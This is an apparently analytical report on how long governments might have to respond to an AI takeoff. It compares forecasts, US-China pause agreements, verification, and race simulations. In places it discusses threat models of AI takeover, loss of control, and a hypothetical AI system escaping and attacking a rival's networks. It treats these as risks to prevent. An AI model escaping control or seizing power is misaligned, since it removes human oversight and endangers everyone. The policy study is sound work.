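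The benefits of a pause are also uncertain. Gan finds that a 24-month joint pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if all danger ends when the first country reaches TED-AI. If the second country continues its takeoff after that, the chance is 79 percent even with the pause. In that case, the pause would have to lead to a lasting arrangement for the period after it.

Some of the model's other simplifications make agreement look too easy. For example, it leaves out false alarms, which could restart the race by mistake. Gan also treats each review of the agreement as a single decision with no later rounds. This makes agreement look too hard, because the prospect of years of future cooperation might persuade a country to comply.

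### Could the parties stop computing power from growing?

The response window shrinks because Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing, but the parties could agree to limit that growth. If they froze computing power when the pause began, the model's catch-up time would stay at about 15 months for as long as the freeze lasted. If computing power doubled every year instead of every six months, the agreement could hold until about month 42. For the agreement to last through a five-year pause, computing power could double no faster than about every 15 months. These calculations keep the main example's other assumptions.

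Plan A, by contrast, relies on more computing power for much of its progress in AI. Hamamoto explains that the plan slows improvements in algorithms because a government can switch off a data centre, but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm. More computing power also brings economic growth, which is meant to keep the public and both governments in favour of the agreement.

Every data centre built during a pause makes a later race faster. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports that Tom Davidson calls this extra computing power "dry tinder". In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. Under Gan's assumptions, four years of doubling every six months would multiply computing power by 256 and research speed by 16, so a year's research would take about three weeks.

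The AI Futures Project proposes to deal with this by letting each country destroy the other's new data centres. One method is to design chips that stop working unless they keep receiving codes from the rival country. Another is to put the new data centres where the rival could easily reach them, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, both countries would lose the computing power they had added since it began. In Gan's terms, that would return the response window to roughly its original length.

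Davidson doubts that the threat of destroying data centres would deter cheating as well as nuclear weapons deter attack. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, and by the 2030s much of its economy might depend on them. The rival might therefore cheat, betting that the country would tolerate the breach. Kokotajlo replies that the losses should be high, so that countries destroy data centres only when they face something worse, and not over a trade dispute. That makes the threat useful against an obvious attempt to build superintelligence but much weaker against a series of small breaches.

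One contributor to an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan would rather restrict the supply of chips heavily and let algorithms improve, and thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The AI Futures Project accepts that this would be easier to enforce. It would also avoid a build-up of computing power, but it would give up the rapid growth that makes Plan A attractive.

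### Better algorithms and MIRI's stricter agreement

A limit on chips would not remove the danger that better algorithms make each chip more useful. If the computing power needed for a given result fell by two-thirds every year, then in a little over four years a secret programme with 1 percent of today's chips could do as much as all of today's chips can do now.

For this reason, one critic in the same discussion argues that limits on data centres alone can't prevent human extinction. The critic expects that as long as researchers can publish freely, someone will probably find an algorithm that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wants the US and China to place officials in each other's laboratories, and wants governments to restrict the spread of advanced AI research. Plan A would do almost the opposite by requiring research to be published.

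Another contributor replies that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If a hidden programme could therefore improve its algorithms at only a tenth of the assumed rate, it would need about 42 years instead of four. How long any agreement based on counting chips can last depends heavily on how much progress is possible on small machines, which nobody has settled.

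If Chinese and American officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm and could run it in secret. The agreement would then last only if each government was frightened enough to leave the algorithm alone, even though its rival might be using it. That would take much more fear than keeping an agreement in which each side can see what the other is doing.

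The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a stricter agreement in 2025. It would limit the computing power anyone can use to train a model, and would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. The restrictions would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, so they have no planned end like the one in 2040. The proposal includes draft treaty text, methods for finding and monitoring existing chips, and a plan for phasing in the terms.

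The main differences from Plan A concern what may continue during the agreement:

| | Plan A | MIRI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training stronger models | Continues under a shared limit until 2035 | Stops above a fixed amount of computing power |
| AI research | Mostly public, with some limits on better algorithms | Banned where it leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification |
| Planned end | Development resumes in 2040 | None until superintelligence can be developed safely |

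MIRI's agreement would stop development earlier, so a cheating country would have further to go. The research ban would also slow the improvements that make hidden chips more dangerous. But governments can't see what a few researchers are working out in private the way they can see a large data centre from space. And once everyone else had stopped, even slow progress could eventually put a secret programme ahead.

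According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), MIRI's Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects that people who rely on AI to help make superintelligence safe will reach wrong answers and continue when they should stop. But he thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down completely. The AI Futures Project takes a shutdown seriously as an alternative, but expects it to be harder to agree on and less stable, because it offers the public and governments fewer benefits along the way.

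### Would governments keep renewing it?

An agreement can also end for reasons unrelated to computing power. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties lasted for decades before tensions over Ukraine helped to end them, while the 2015 deal with Iran barely survived two years. Plan A would have to last from 2029 to 2040, through at least two American presidential elections. It would have a 57 percent chance of lasting those 11 years if its chance of collapsing were 5 percent a year, and a 31 percent chance if it were 10 percent. Alexander therefore thinks the parties should aim to finish within a decade or two.

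Several critics think the agreement would never begin. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that the scenario expects political leaders to accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028. The reader also thinks a government that accepted this view would probably take over the AI companies rather than leave such a dangerous technology in private hands. A takeover would make the public research that Plan A relies on harder to obtain, because governments guard military programmes more closely than companies guard products.

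Others object to the terms. The writer Ramez Naam argues that Plan A's restrictions violate at least the spirit of American protections for free speech and privacy, and could lead to authoritarian rule. Another critic can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if China chose Canada because the United States could easily seize data centres there. Mowshowitz replies that both sides in a negotiation often make concessions that looked impossible until a crisis, and cites the lockdowns and huge cash payments during the Covid pandemic.

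The hardest disagreement may be over who stays ahead. Two critics quoted by Mowshowitz share Salib and Goldstein's view that China won't accept permanent second place, and one of them also expects Washington to insist on keeping its lead. Plan A favours equality, with companies in many countries catching up through published research. Alexander suggests that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is currently losing.

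In Gan's model, however, equal rivals have the least time to respond to a breach. The terms most likely to bring China into the agreement could therefore make a long pause harder to maintain, unless the countries also made monitoring cheaper or slowed the growth of computing power. They could include both measures in the original agreement, while the United States still had a lead to offer in exchange.

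## Why do the estimates differ so widely?

The published estimates range from six months to more than a decade, mainly because they measure different things. Forecasts of the same interval, from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, have central figures of about one to two years. The remaining disagreement is about how fast AI research accelerates and what a country must do with its lead before rivals can no longer respond.

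The longest estimates are of when AI will transform the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes economic sceptics who expect this in the 2040s or later.

| Estimate | Opening event | Closing event | Method | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, reported by Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Possible AI takeover | Judgement | None given | 6–12 months |
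| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Extrapolation | Within a year | Applies only if the acceleration compounds |
| *AI 2027* | Automated coding | Superintelligence | Scenario | 12 months | 16–18 months at the pace seen so far |
| Kokotajlo's settings for the AI Futures Model | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Simulation | 12 months | 21 months with Lifland's figure for research taste |
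| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Simulation and judgement | About 2 years | 30% chance of under 1 year, 40% of over 3 |
| Gan's takeoff | Automated Coder | TED-AI | Assumption | 18 months | 9–36 months tested |
| Gan's catch-up time | Leader halts | Follower draws level | Race model | 12 months | 4.4–20 months |
| Gan's pause | Pause begins | Agreement can no longer hold | Game model | 18.9 months | From zero to no limit |
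| Kwa, for METR | Early 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | Simulation | About 6.5 years | Early to mid-2030s in most runs |
| Sytsma | A lead in AI begins | Leader's income is 100 times the follower's | Economic simulation | About 10 years with an intelligence explosion | Follower catches up in a fifth of all runs |
| Kreps | 2025 | Full AGI | Assumption | None given | 15–30 years |
| Economic sceptics | 2026 | AI transforms the economy | Judgement | None given | 14 years or more |

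### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

Mowshowitz lists six events that people may mean when they give AI "timelines", including the creation of a system with particular abilities, the point of no return, a visible AI takeover and the death of everyone.

Only three estimates in the table cover the period from automated coding to superintelligence. Their central figures are 12 months, 12 months and about two years, the last interpolated between Lifland's probabilities. The longest of these is about twice the shortest, compared with more than ten times across the whole table. Gan's 18-month estimate ends earlier, at TED-AI, so it would be somewhat longer if it ran to superintelligence.

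The choice of starting point affects the estimates as much as the choice of endpoint. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Adding each forecaster's central estimate of takeoff length gives superintelligence in about mid-2029 and mid-2032, respectively. These dates are rough because medians don't add exactly. They are three years apart, but two of those years come from the disagreement over when the Automated Coder will arrive. If the window opens at that milestone, the two estimates of its length differ by only about a year.

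Lifland's and Kokotajlo's central estimates are close, but the uncertainty within each forecast is much larger than the difference between them. Lifland, for example, thinks takeoff could take less than one year or more than three.

### Which assumptions matter most?

The remaining disagreement about how long the window lasts has five main sources: whether AI research speeds itself up, how much scarce computing power limits it, how fast knowledge reaches rivals, how large a lead must be to be decisive, and how long it takes to build things in the physical world.

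Suppose that the window opens at the Automated Coder. The leader takes T months to reach superintelligence and then starts expanding its industry, which doubles in output every D months. A rival with equally large industry reaches superintelligence h months after the leader and only then begins to expand. The window closes when the leader produces k times as much as the rival:

W = T + D × log₂(k), provided that 2^(h/D) is at least k

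The condition is needed because the leader's advantage stops growing once the rival's industry grows as fast as the leader's. If the advantage is still below k at that point, industrial growth alone never closes the window.

In the baseline case, superintelligence is five doublings of research speed away, the first doubling takes four months, and the ratio b is 1. Growth in computing power also doubles research speed every year, so T is 13 months. If D is 6 months, h is 12 months and k is 3, the window lasts about 23 months. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

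| Assumption | Baseline | Change that favours an early close | Change that favours a late close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of research speed, compared with the last | Equally long | 30% shorter: 18 months | 20% longer: 27 months |
| Added chips double research speed | Every year | Every 6 months: 20 months | Never: 30 months |
| Rival reaches superintelligence | 12 months later | 24 months later: 23 months | 6 months later: never closes |
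| Production advantage needed | 3 times | 1.5 times: 17 months | 10 times: never closes |
| Industrial output doubles | Every 6 months | Every 3 months: 18 months | Every year: never closes |

Changing the assumptions about research moves the date when the window closes by at most seven months. Changing the other three assumptions can mean that it never closes. If a rival copies quickly enough, or industry grows slowly enough, the leader stays ahead but does not become dominant.

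The ranking changes if the leader can win with a cyberattack as soon as it has superintelligence. The baseline window is then 13 months, and only the two research assumptions affect its length. Those assumptions also matter most if the danger is loss of control during takeoff. This helps explain why believers in the extinction doctrine concentrate on how fast research accelerates, while believers in the dominance doctrine must also explain how a lead in software would give the leader power over a nuclear-armed rival.

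The inputs are invented, and realistic changes to them could be larger than the ones in the table. For example, if superintelligence were ten doublings away instead of five, the window would last 30 months.

### What the evidence says about these assumptions

Measurements of how much AI research speeds itself up still vary widely. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. The November forecasters inferred from an overall doubling that AI had multiplied the pace of research by about 1.7. If the overall figure were 1.4 and AI's share of the increase were still 80 percent, AI would have multiplied the pace by only 1.3. Across METR's wider range, AI's contribution could be between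 1.1 and 2.1 times.

Forecasters have also revised their view of how computing power affects the speed of a takeoff. A better training method helps only after a company has trained a model with it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added this training step to its forecasting model, which reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, went further and gave a 25 percent chance that steps missing from the forecasting model would keep any takeoff from finishing in under six months. He also narrowed the range at the slow end, because he thought AI's help with making chips would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely.

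The sharpest disagreement is over whether the leader's advances will spread to its rivals. Amadori and colleagues describe a dominance doctrine, which holds that once AI automates its own research, any gap between the leader and the others can only grow. Lifland and colleagues also expect an early superhuman AI researcher, but they think China could probably steal the method for training it and perhaps the model itself. If they are right, a fast takeoff in the United States might produce two superintelligences a few months apart. In the example above, that would keep industry from closing the window but would not prevent loss of control.

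### How fast would developers choose to go?

Some estimates differ because forecasters make different assumptions about what people will do, rather than about what AI can do. In August, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it hadn't made clear whether its forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Its forecasts now assume that companies move as fast as the technology permits. A forecaster who expects regulation to slow development could give a later date while agreeing with the group on every technical question.

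Gan estimates how much this could matter. In his model, companies compete for a commercial prize that is more likely to go to the first to finish, while each bears only part of the risk it creates. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, a figure Gan chose as an input. If the same companies adopted the common pace that served their joint interests best, they would take 69 months. The number of competitors matters as well:

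| Arrangement | Takeoff length |
|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 14.6 months |
| Three companies race | 18 months |
| Two companies race | 27.7 months |
| Three companies adopt the best common pace that delays them by no more than a year | 30 months |
| Three companies adopt the best common pace | 69 months |

The 69-month figure depends on a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed, which gives even profit-seeking companies a strong reason to wait. Still, the difference between the first and last rows comes entirely from incentives, since the technology is the same in both.

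Recent policy has not changed those incentives much. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, such an accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

### What if AI is a normal technology?

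The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread over decades, as earlier technologies did. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) summarises this possibility as one in which even human-level AI matters no more than the internet or smartphones, and changes society slowly enough for people to adapt without large disruptions.

Electricity shows why adoption can take so long. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s, after their owners reorganised production around electric motors. If AI follows a similar course, no single brief period will settle the outcome, and governments will have decades to write rules, see how they work and revise them.

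Many sceptics reach a similar conclusion because they doubt the technology itself. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues 143 lines of reasoning about existential risk from AI. Ten of the speakers it covers see no credible near-term path to superintelligence because they think progress is narrow and gradual. Two others expect physical and infrastructural limits to prevent a fast takeover. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites critics, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who think arguments for an intelligence explosion often rest on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth.

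The main reply is that adoption is separate from invention. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that a person can expect powerful AI soon and still expect it to spread slowly. An AI company doesn't have to wait for hospitals and factories to reorganise before it uses its own models for research. Adoption can also be quick where little else has to change. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project.

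Slow adoption would prevent the window from closing in some ways but not others. In the example above, if industry doubles only once a year, the leader never gains a threefold advantage. But neither a cyberattack nor an escape from human control requires millions of businesses to adopt AI. To show that there is no window, supporters of the normal-technology view would also need to show that a system running in a few data centres could not do anything decisive.

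The evidence from Anthropic counts against the idea that AI research will change slowly, but Lorica notes that much of it comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. If the parts of research without clear answers are hard to automate, progress in AI labs could slow for some of the same reasons as adoption elsewhere. The normal-technology view is therefore stronger as a forecast about factories and public services than about AI companies.

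### How independent are the estimates?

Several estimates in the first table share the same inputs. Gan takes the 18-month takeoff, the six-month lead, the 12-month catch-up time and the 75 percent risk of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan's takeoff is about as long as the group's own forecasts, but this doesn't independently confirm either. Gan works out what would follow if those inputs were correct.

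Kwa's model also started from the AI Futures Model. It is a useful test of whether a simpler structure gives similar dates, but it makes many of the same assumptions about how automation works.

The short forecasts of November 2026 share another source, METR's report. Lifland and colleagues say it was the biggest reason they changed their minds, and Cotra and Davidson also drew conclusions from it. Kokotajlo and Lifland also commented on Cotra's essay. METR's team spent 11 weeks studying one company and interviewed about 15 of its employees. If the team overestimated how much AI contributed, most of the November forecasts are too short for the same reason.

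In August, the AI Futures Project used three methods to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, and they gave similar dates. One extrapolated the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, another used AI companies' revenue, and the third used how much AI speeds up programmers. The agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the parameters for all three methods himself, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards results that confirmed their views.

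The date from his third method depends much more on how fast AI's effect on programming speed grows than on the exact definition of the milestone. He estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and points to May 2028. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's employee surveys imply after an adjustment, the date would be November 2027. Raising the required speed-up from 20 to 32 times would delay the date by less than four months.

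Estimates of industrial growth are more independent of forecasts of AI research. Binder's estimates are based on US government data and would be the same even if those forecasts were all wrong. But they concern what happens after takeoff, so they can't confirm how long takeoff lasts.

### Why have the forecasts moved so much?

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, mostly by improving its model. Its account of the five-year version shows how little of the change came from events:

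| Change to the model | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it has automated coding | About 2 years later |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year later |
| Updated parameter estimates | About 1 year later |

The largest item partly corrected a mistake. The older model implicitly assumed that improvements in AI software never get harder to find, and it also had a bug that exaggerated AI's early help with research. Slower-than-expected progress on coding tasks accounted for only about 0.6 years of the total.

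New results played a larger part in the April 2026 revision, which moved the medians about 18 months earlier. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4. But he also lowered the requirement for the Automated Coder from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. At a four-month doubling time, that judgement alone moves a simple forecast about six months earlier.

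The shape of the trend matters even more. In December, Kokotajlo's version of the model assumed that successive doublings of task length get easier. Removing that assumption alone pushed the forecast for the Automated Coder back five years, to 2034. Removing it and also using the faster four-month doubling time gave 2030.

These revisions make the dates look fragile, but the takeoff estimates are based on less evidence. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines, because researchers understand an intelligence explosion poorly and have given it little attention. He expected arguments over how to model takeoff to matter more than measurements, and doubted that much evidence would appear within a year. METR published its report 11 months later, but it measured research that people still directed, so the results cannot show whether progress would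 keep accelerating after AI replaced them.

### Do short timelines mean a fast takeoff?

If the Automated Coder comes early in the AI Futures Model, takeoff also tends to be faster. In the simulations from December 2025, doublings shortened at least as quickly as in the forecast behind *AI 2027* in 35 percent of the runs where a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, compared with 17 percent of all runs.

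The link makes sense because automation that greatly speeds up research would bring the Automated Coder closer and then also shorten the time to superintelligence. But part of the correlation comes from the forecasters' assumption that AI which improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at research taste, and the simulations can't test that assumption.

Kokotajlo doubts the model is right about this. If the Automated Coder arrives late, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then. The first methods to reach the milestone may also use those chips inefficiently, leaving AI researchers with large improvements they could make quickly. On this argument, a later start could lead to an extremely fast takeoff.

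Suppose that, in the baseline example, the Automated Coder arrives two years later and extra chips have made research four times as fast by then. The first doubling then takes one month instead of four, and takeoff shrinks from 13 months to about four and a half. Superintelligence still arrives about 15 months later than it otherwise would. Governments would have more time before the Automated Coder arrives and much less after it, so the delay would help them only if they began work before that milestone.

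## What should institutions do if the window is months, years or a decade?

If the window lasts months, governments and companies will have to rely on existing channels, on terms they agreed beforehand, or on the leader giving up part of its lead. One to three years could be enough for a narrow deal between the United States and China, if inspectors already have working equipment. A decade would give governments time to build institutions in stages and correct their mistakes. Nobody knows how long the window will last, so most proposals from 2026 concern what to prepare now.

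### What each year of delay costs

In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that takeoff, the period from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, would last less than a year and a 60 percent chance that it would last less than three. If superintelligence closes the window, then by his estimates a body that governments set up to supervise AI development would have a 70 percent chance of being in time if it were ready one year after the Automated Coder, but only a 40 percent chance if it took three years.

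Delay is most expensive at the beginning. Each month costs 2.5 percentage points on average during the first year, and 1.25 points during the next two. The body will also need time to have any effect. If it takes six months to do anything useful, then a body that opens after one year is really a year and a half late, and its chance falls to about 63 percent. (This spreads Lifland's odds evenly between the first and third years.)

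All these chances would be lower if people lost control of AI before it reached superintelligence. The estimates are also a year old. In August, the AI Futures Project (2026) added a training step to its model, which slows takeoff. But in the same update, Lifland raised his median for how fast research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, which speeds takeoff up.

### CHARTS, an early attempt to date a treaty

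When GPT-4 was new, the Bristol AI Safety Centre wrote a forecast of whether a treaty called CHARTS could arrive in time. The researcher Oliver Guest had proposed the treaty in 2023. Its members would forbid large training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful but misaligned AI. They would check compliance with inspections and chips that log their own activity, and stop exporting AI hardware to countries outside the treaty.

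The forecast starts from a "risk awareness moment", when leading policymakers become worried enough about extreme risks for drastic measures to be possible, though not certain. It then adds up the steps that follow:

| Step | Main estimate | Hopeful estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the treaty | 4 years | 1–2 years |
| Entry into force | 6 months | 6 months |
| Starting enforcement | 6–12 months | 1–3 months |
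| Total | 5–5.5 years | 19–33 months |

The shorter estimate for negotiation was the forecaster's first guess, which they replaced with Guest's more thoroughly researched figure. The shorter estimate for enforcement assumes that industry has prepared, for instance by letting outsiders monitor chips before any law requires it.

If the moment came in December 2026, enforcement would begin between December 2031 and June 2032 on the main estimate. That is about four years after Kokotajlo's April median for the Automated Coder and up to two years after Lifland's. The chance of the treaty arriving before superintelligence would be 55 to 63 percent, based on Lifland's date and his odds for takeoff. On the hopeful estimate, enforcement would begin between July 2028 and September 2029, before Lifland's median date and at most about 15 months after Kokotajlo's. Both forecasters have since come to expect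 faster progress.

The forecaster estimated at least a 40 percent chance of enough time, and considered three ways the treaty could become useless. AI might grow so efficient that controlling chips no longer restrained it (20 to 40 percent likely). It might take political power within a year of becoming able to transform the economy (over 80 percent). Or, about two years before AI reached that level, people might come to depend on it too heavily to turn back (60 to 80 percent), in which case the window could close before takeoff had properly begun.

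The weakest part of the forecast is its starting point. It gave a 44 percent chance that American policymakers had already had their moment and a 54 percent chance that Chinese policymakers had. A treaty needs both countries, and if the two events were independent, the chance of both was 24 percent. The forecast also gave a 60 percent chance that the moment would come by 2026. It is still hard to say whether it did, since the two presidents discuss the dangers of AI but have no agreement that limits how fast companies develop it.

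Six months for entry into force may also be too short. Countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but it did not enter into force until April 1997.

### With months, use what already exists

The main existing channel between the United States and China dates from September 2026. Before the two presidents met that month, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on its most dangerous risks. The outcome was narrower still: according to Axios, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents.

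The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

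An incident channel suits a window of months because officials can use it without negotiating anything further. If an American AI system escaped and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could tell Beijing within hours that it had not ordered the attack. That might prevent a war, but it would not slow the AI race.

Governments could do more in a few months if they had already agreed what to do when AI reached a certain point. The Institute for Progress proposes this kind of "if-then" pacing for the United States. Officials would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power out of that research and into serving customers or making AI safer. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still accept the same threshold,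 because those who expect slow progress would not expect companies to cross it.

The threshold for slowing down has to be something both sides can recognise. Suppose the United States and China had agreed to slow down once AI capabilities were advancing twice as fast as before. METR's November estimate for Anthropic centred on a doubling, but the range was wide and most of the best evidence was confidential. The two governments could have argued for months over whether the condition had been met. A published test score or a serious escape by an AI system would be a cruder threshold, but easier to agree on.

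The response needs planning too. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could halt progress at American companies almost at once by requiring them to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. Two rival countries would find it harder to check each other's compliance with such a rule. Without preparation, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips.

Companies could move before governments do. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September asked the leading AI companies to negotiate and set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with third parties checking that they kept to it. The letter proposes this in addition to government action, on the grounds that AI will probably advance faster than governments can respond.

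### How a leader can spend its lead

A leading country can also slow down without its rival's agreement and use its lead to make its AI safer. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain about a year this way, compared with years or possibly decades from an international agreement. The slowdown would have to cover every leading American company.

Gan simulates a leader that pauses for 12 months on reaching the Automated Coder while its rival keeps racing. The leader moves the computing power it would have spent on stronger AI into safety research. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent in a full-speed race to 29 percent. The research makes all the leader's later models less dangerous, and its AI is still weak enough during the pause that waiting adds little risk. The rival catches up in month 12, but by then the leader has four times as much computing power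 as when it paused, and it pulls ahead again.

A monthly risk ceiling has the opposite effect, raising the chance of catastrophe to 97 percent. The leader must slow down just enough to keep each month's risk below a limit. Early in takeoff its AI is too weak to come near the limit, so it hardly slows until late, when AI is most dangerous. The rival then catches up and has highly capable AI too, but it knows less about safety and has no limit of its own. Both countries stay at that dangerous level longer than they would in a race. The rival's AI accounts for 47 points of the 97, up from 13 in the race. A government that looked only at its own companies would miss this, because the ceiling reduces the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent.

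The table compares these measures with others that Gan simulated. The last column shows the results without the assumption that the first country to finish its takeoff also ends the danger from the other.

| What the leader does while its rival races | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both takeoffs run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
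| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of computing power on stronger AI, 25% on safety and 70% on customers | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps to a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The last four rows resemble the AI Futures Project's four options for regulating American companies. The group would start with a simple pause as a stopgap. It would then either require companies to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, or allow them to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The final option is a limit on risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company. The group considers this the best system if governments can run it well, but it does worst in Gan's simulation.

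The group prefers a risk limit because it slows development late in takeoff, when the danger is greatest and AI can help most with safety research. Gan's result shows how much that depends on the rival. The AI Futures Project would allow for this by setting the limit at a level the United States could keep to while staying ahead of China, and relaxing it if China accelerated. That might avoid the worst outcome in the simulation, but companies would have the least protection if the race were close at the end.

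A monthly limit on risk also doesn't cap the total. In the AI Futures Project's example, three companies may each run a risk of AI takeover of about 1 percent a month, which adds up to a 42 percent chance over 18 months. If takeoff stretched to 30 months at the same monthly risk, the chance would be 60 percent.

Gan's percentages are illustrative, and even the ranking of the measures depends on assumptions about the risk of a full-speed takeoff and how much safety research helps. If both takeoffs run to completion, fixed shares of computing power reduce the risk more than the 12-month pause, and no measure in the table brings it below 86 percent. A leader that paused alone would then still need an agreement, or some other way to make its rival's AI safe.

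The best time to pause depends on the length of takeoff. Gan finds that in an 18-month takeoff, the leader should pause at the start. In a 36-month takeoff, the best pause begins in month 14.8 and lowers the risk from 87 to 49 percent. A government that paused at the first alarm could therefore use up its lead too soon. Better security would preserve more of its lead. In the 18-month case, halving the rate at which knowledge reaches the rival allows a pause of just over 15 months and reduces the risk to 18 percent.

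### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September and followed with a plan for legislation at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a general pause. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

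Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. If a takeoff involved six generations of models, waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

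Amodei's proposal resembles the rule in Gan's table that lets companies use only older models for research. That rule lowers the leader's own risk from 75 to 68 percent but raises the overall risk if the rival keeps racing, for much the same reason as the ceiling. The 87 percent in the table is not an estimate for Amodei's plan, because the length of the wait could change the result. But the table suggests that a waiting period would be much more useful if China adopted one too.

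### With one to three years, verification decides

A narrow agreement could cover two countries and their largest data centres, and might only pause the training of stronger models. Whether the two countries could finish it within one to three years depends largely on how much of the technical work they had done beforehand.

Suppose the window lasts 24 months, governments take six months to recognise the danger, and negotiations take nine. If engineers start building inspection equipment only when the talks begin and need 18 months, the agreement takes effect just as the window closes. If the equipment already exists, the agreement takes effect nine months earlier. Faster negotiations would make no difference in the first case, because the agreement would still have to wait for the equipment.

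The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks for this kind of preparation but leaves open when governments should start to slow AI down. The Institute for Progress finds that the letter gives little justification for its claims. It nonetheless recommends 23 preparatory measures, several of which would shorten the time needed to reach an agreement:

- CAISI and industry would form a consortium to build and test verification technology. It would share test hardware with researchers and arrange the construction of a data centre that outsiders could fully verify.
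- Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without the other country's cooperation.
- The United States would use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures.

The Institute would also give CAISI at least $84 million a year. It wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to give the United States more time and leverage. But a growing American lead could make China less willing to sign an agreement. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) puts more emphasis on cooperation. It proposed that the two countries use the September dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

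Domestic trials could also help countries prepare. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use 5 to 20 percent of their computing power for safety research and to publish the results. Regulators find it hard to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable, but the publication rule discourages cheating, because a company that used this share to improve its models would have to publish the improvements for its competitors to use. The share would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies misused all of it. Regulators could raise it to about 25 percent once the rules worked. The group also wants governments to choose auditors in advance and decide what access they will have. Two rival countries will find it harder to agree on auditors than one government would, so doing this early could save a good deal of time.

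### With a decade, institutions can learn

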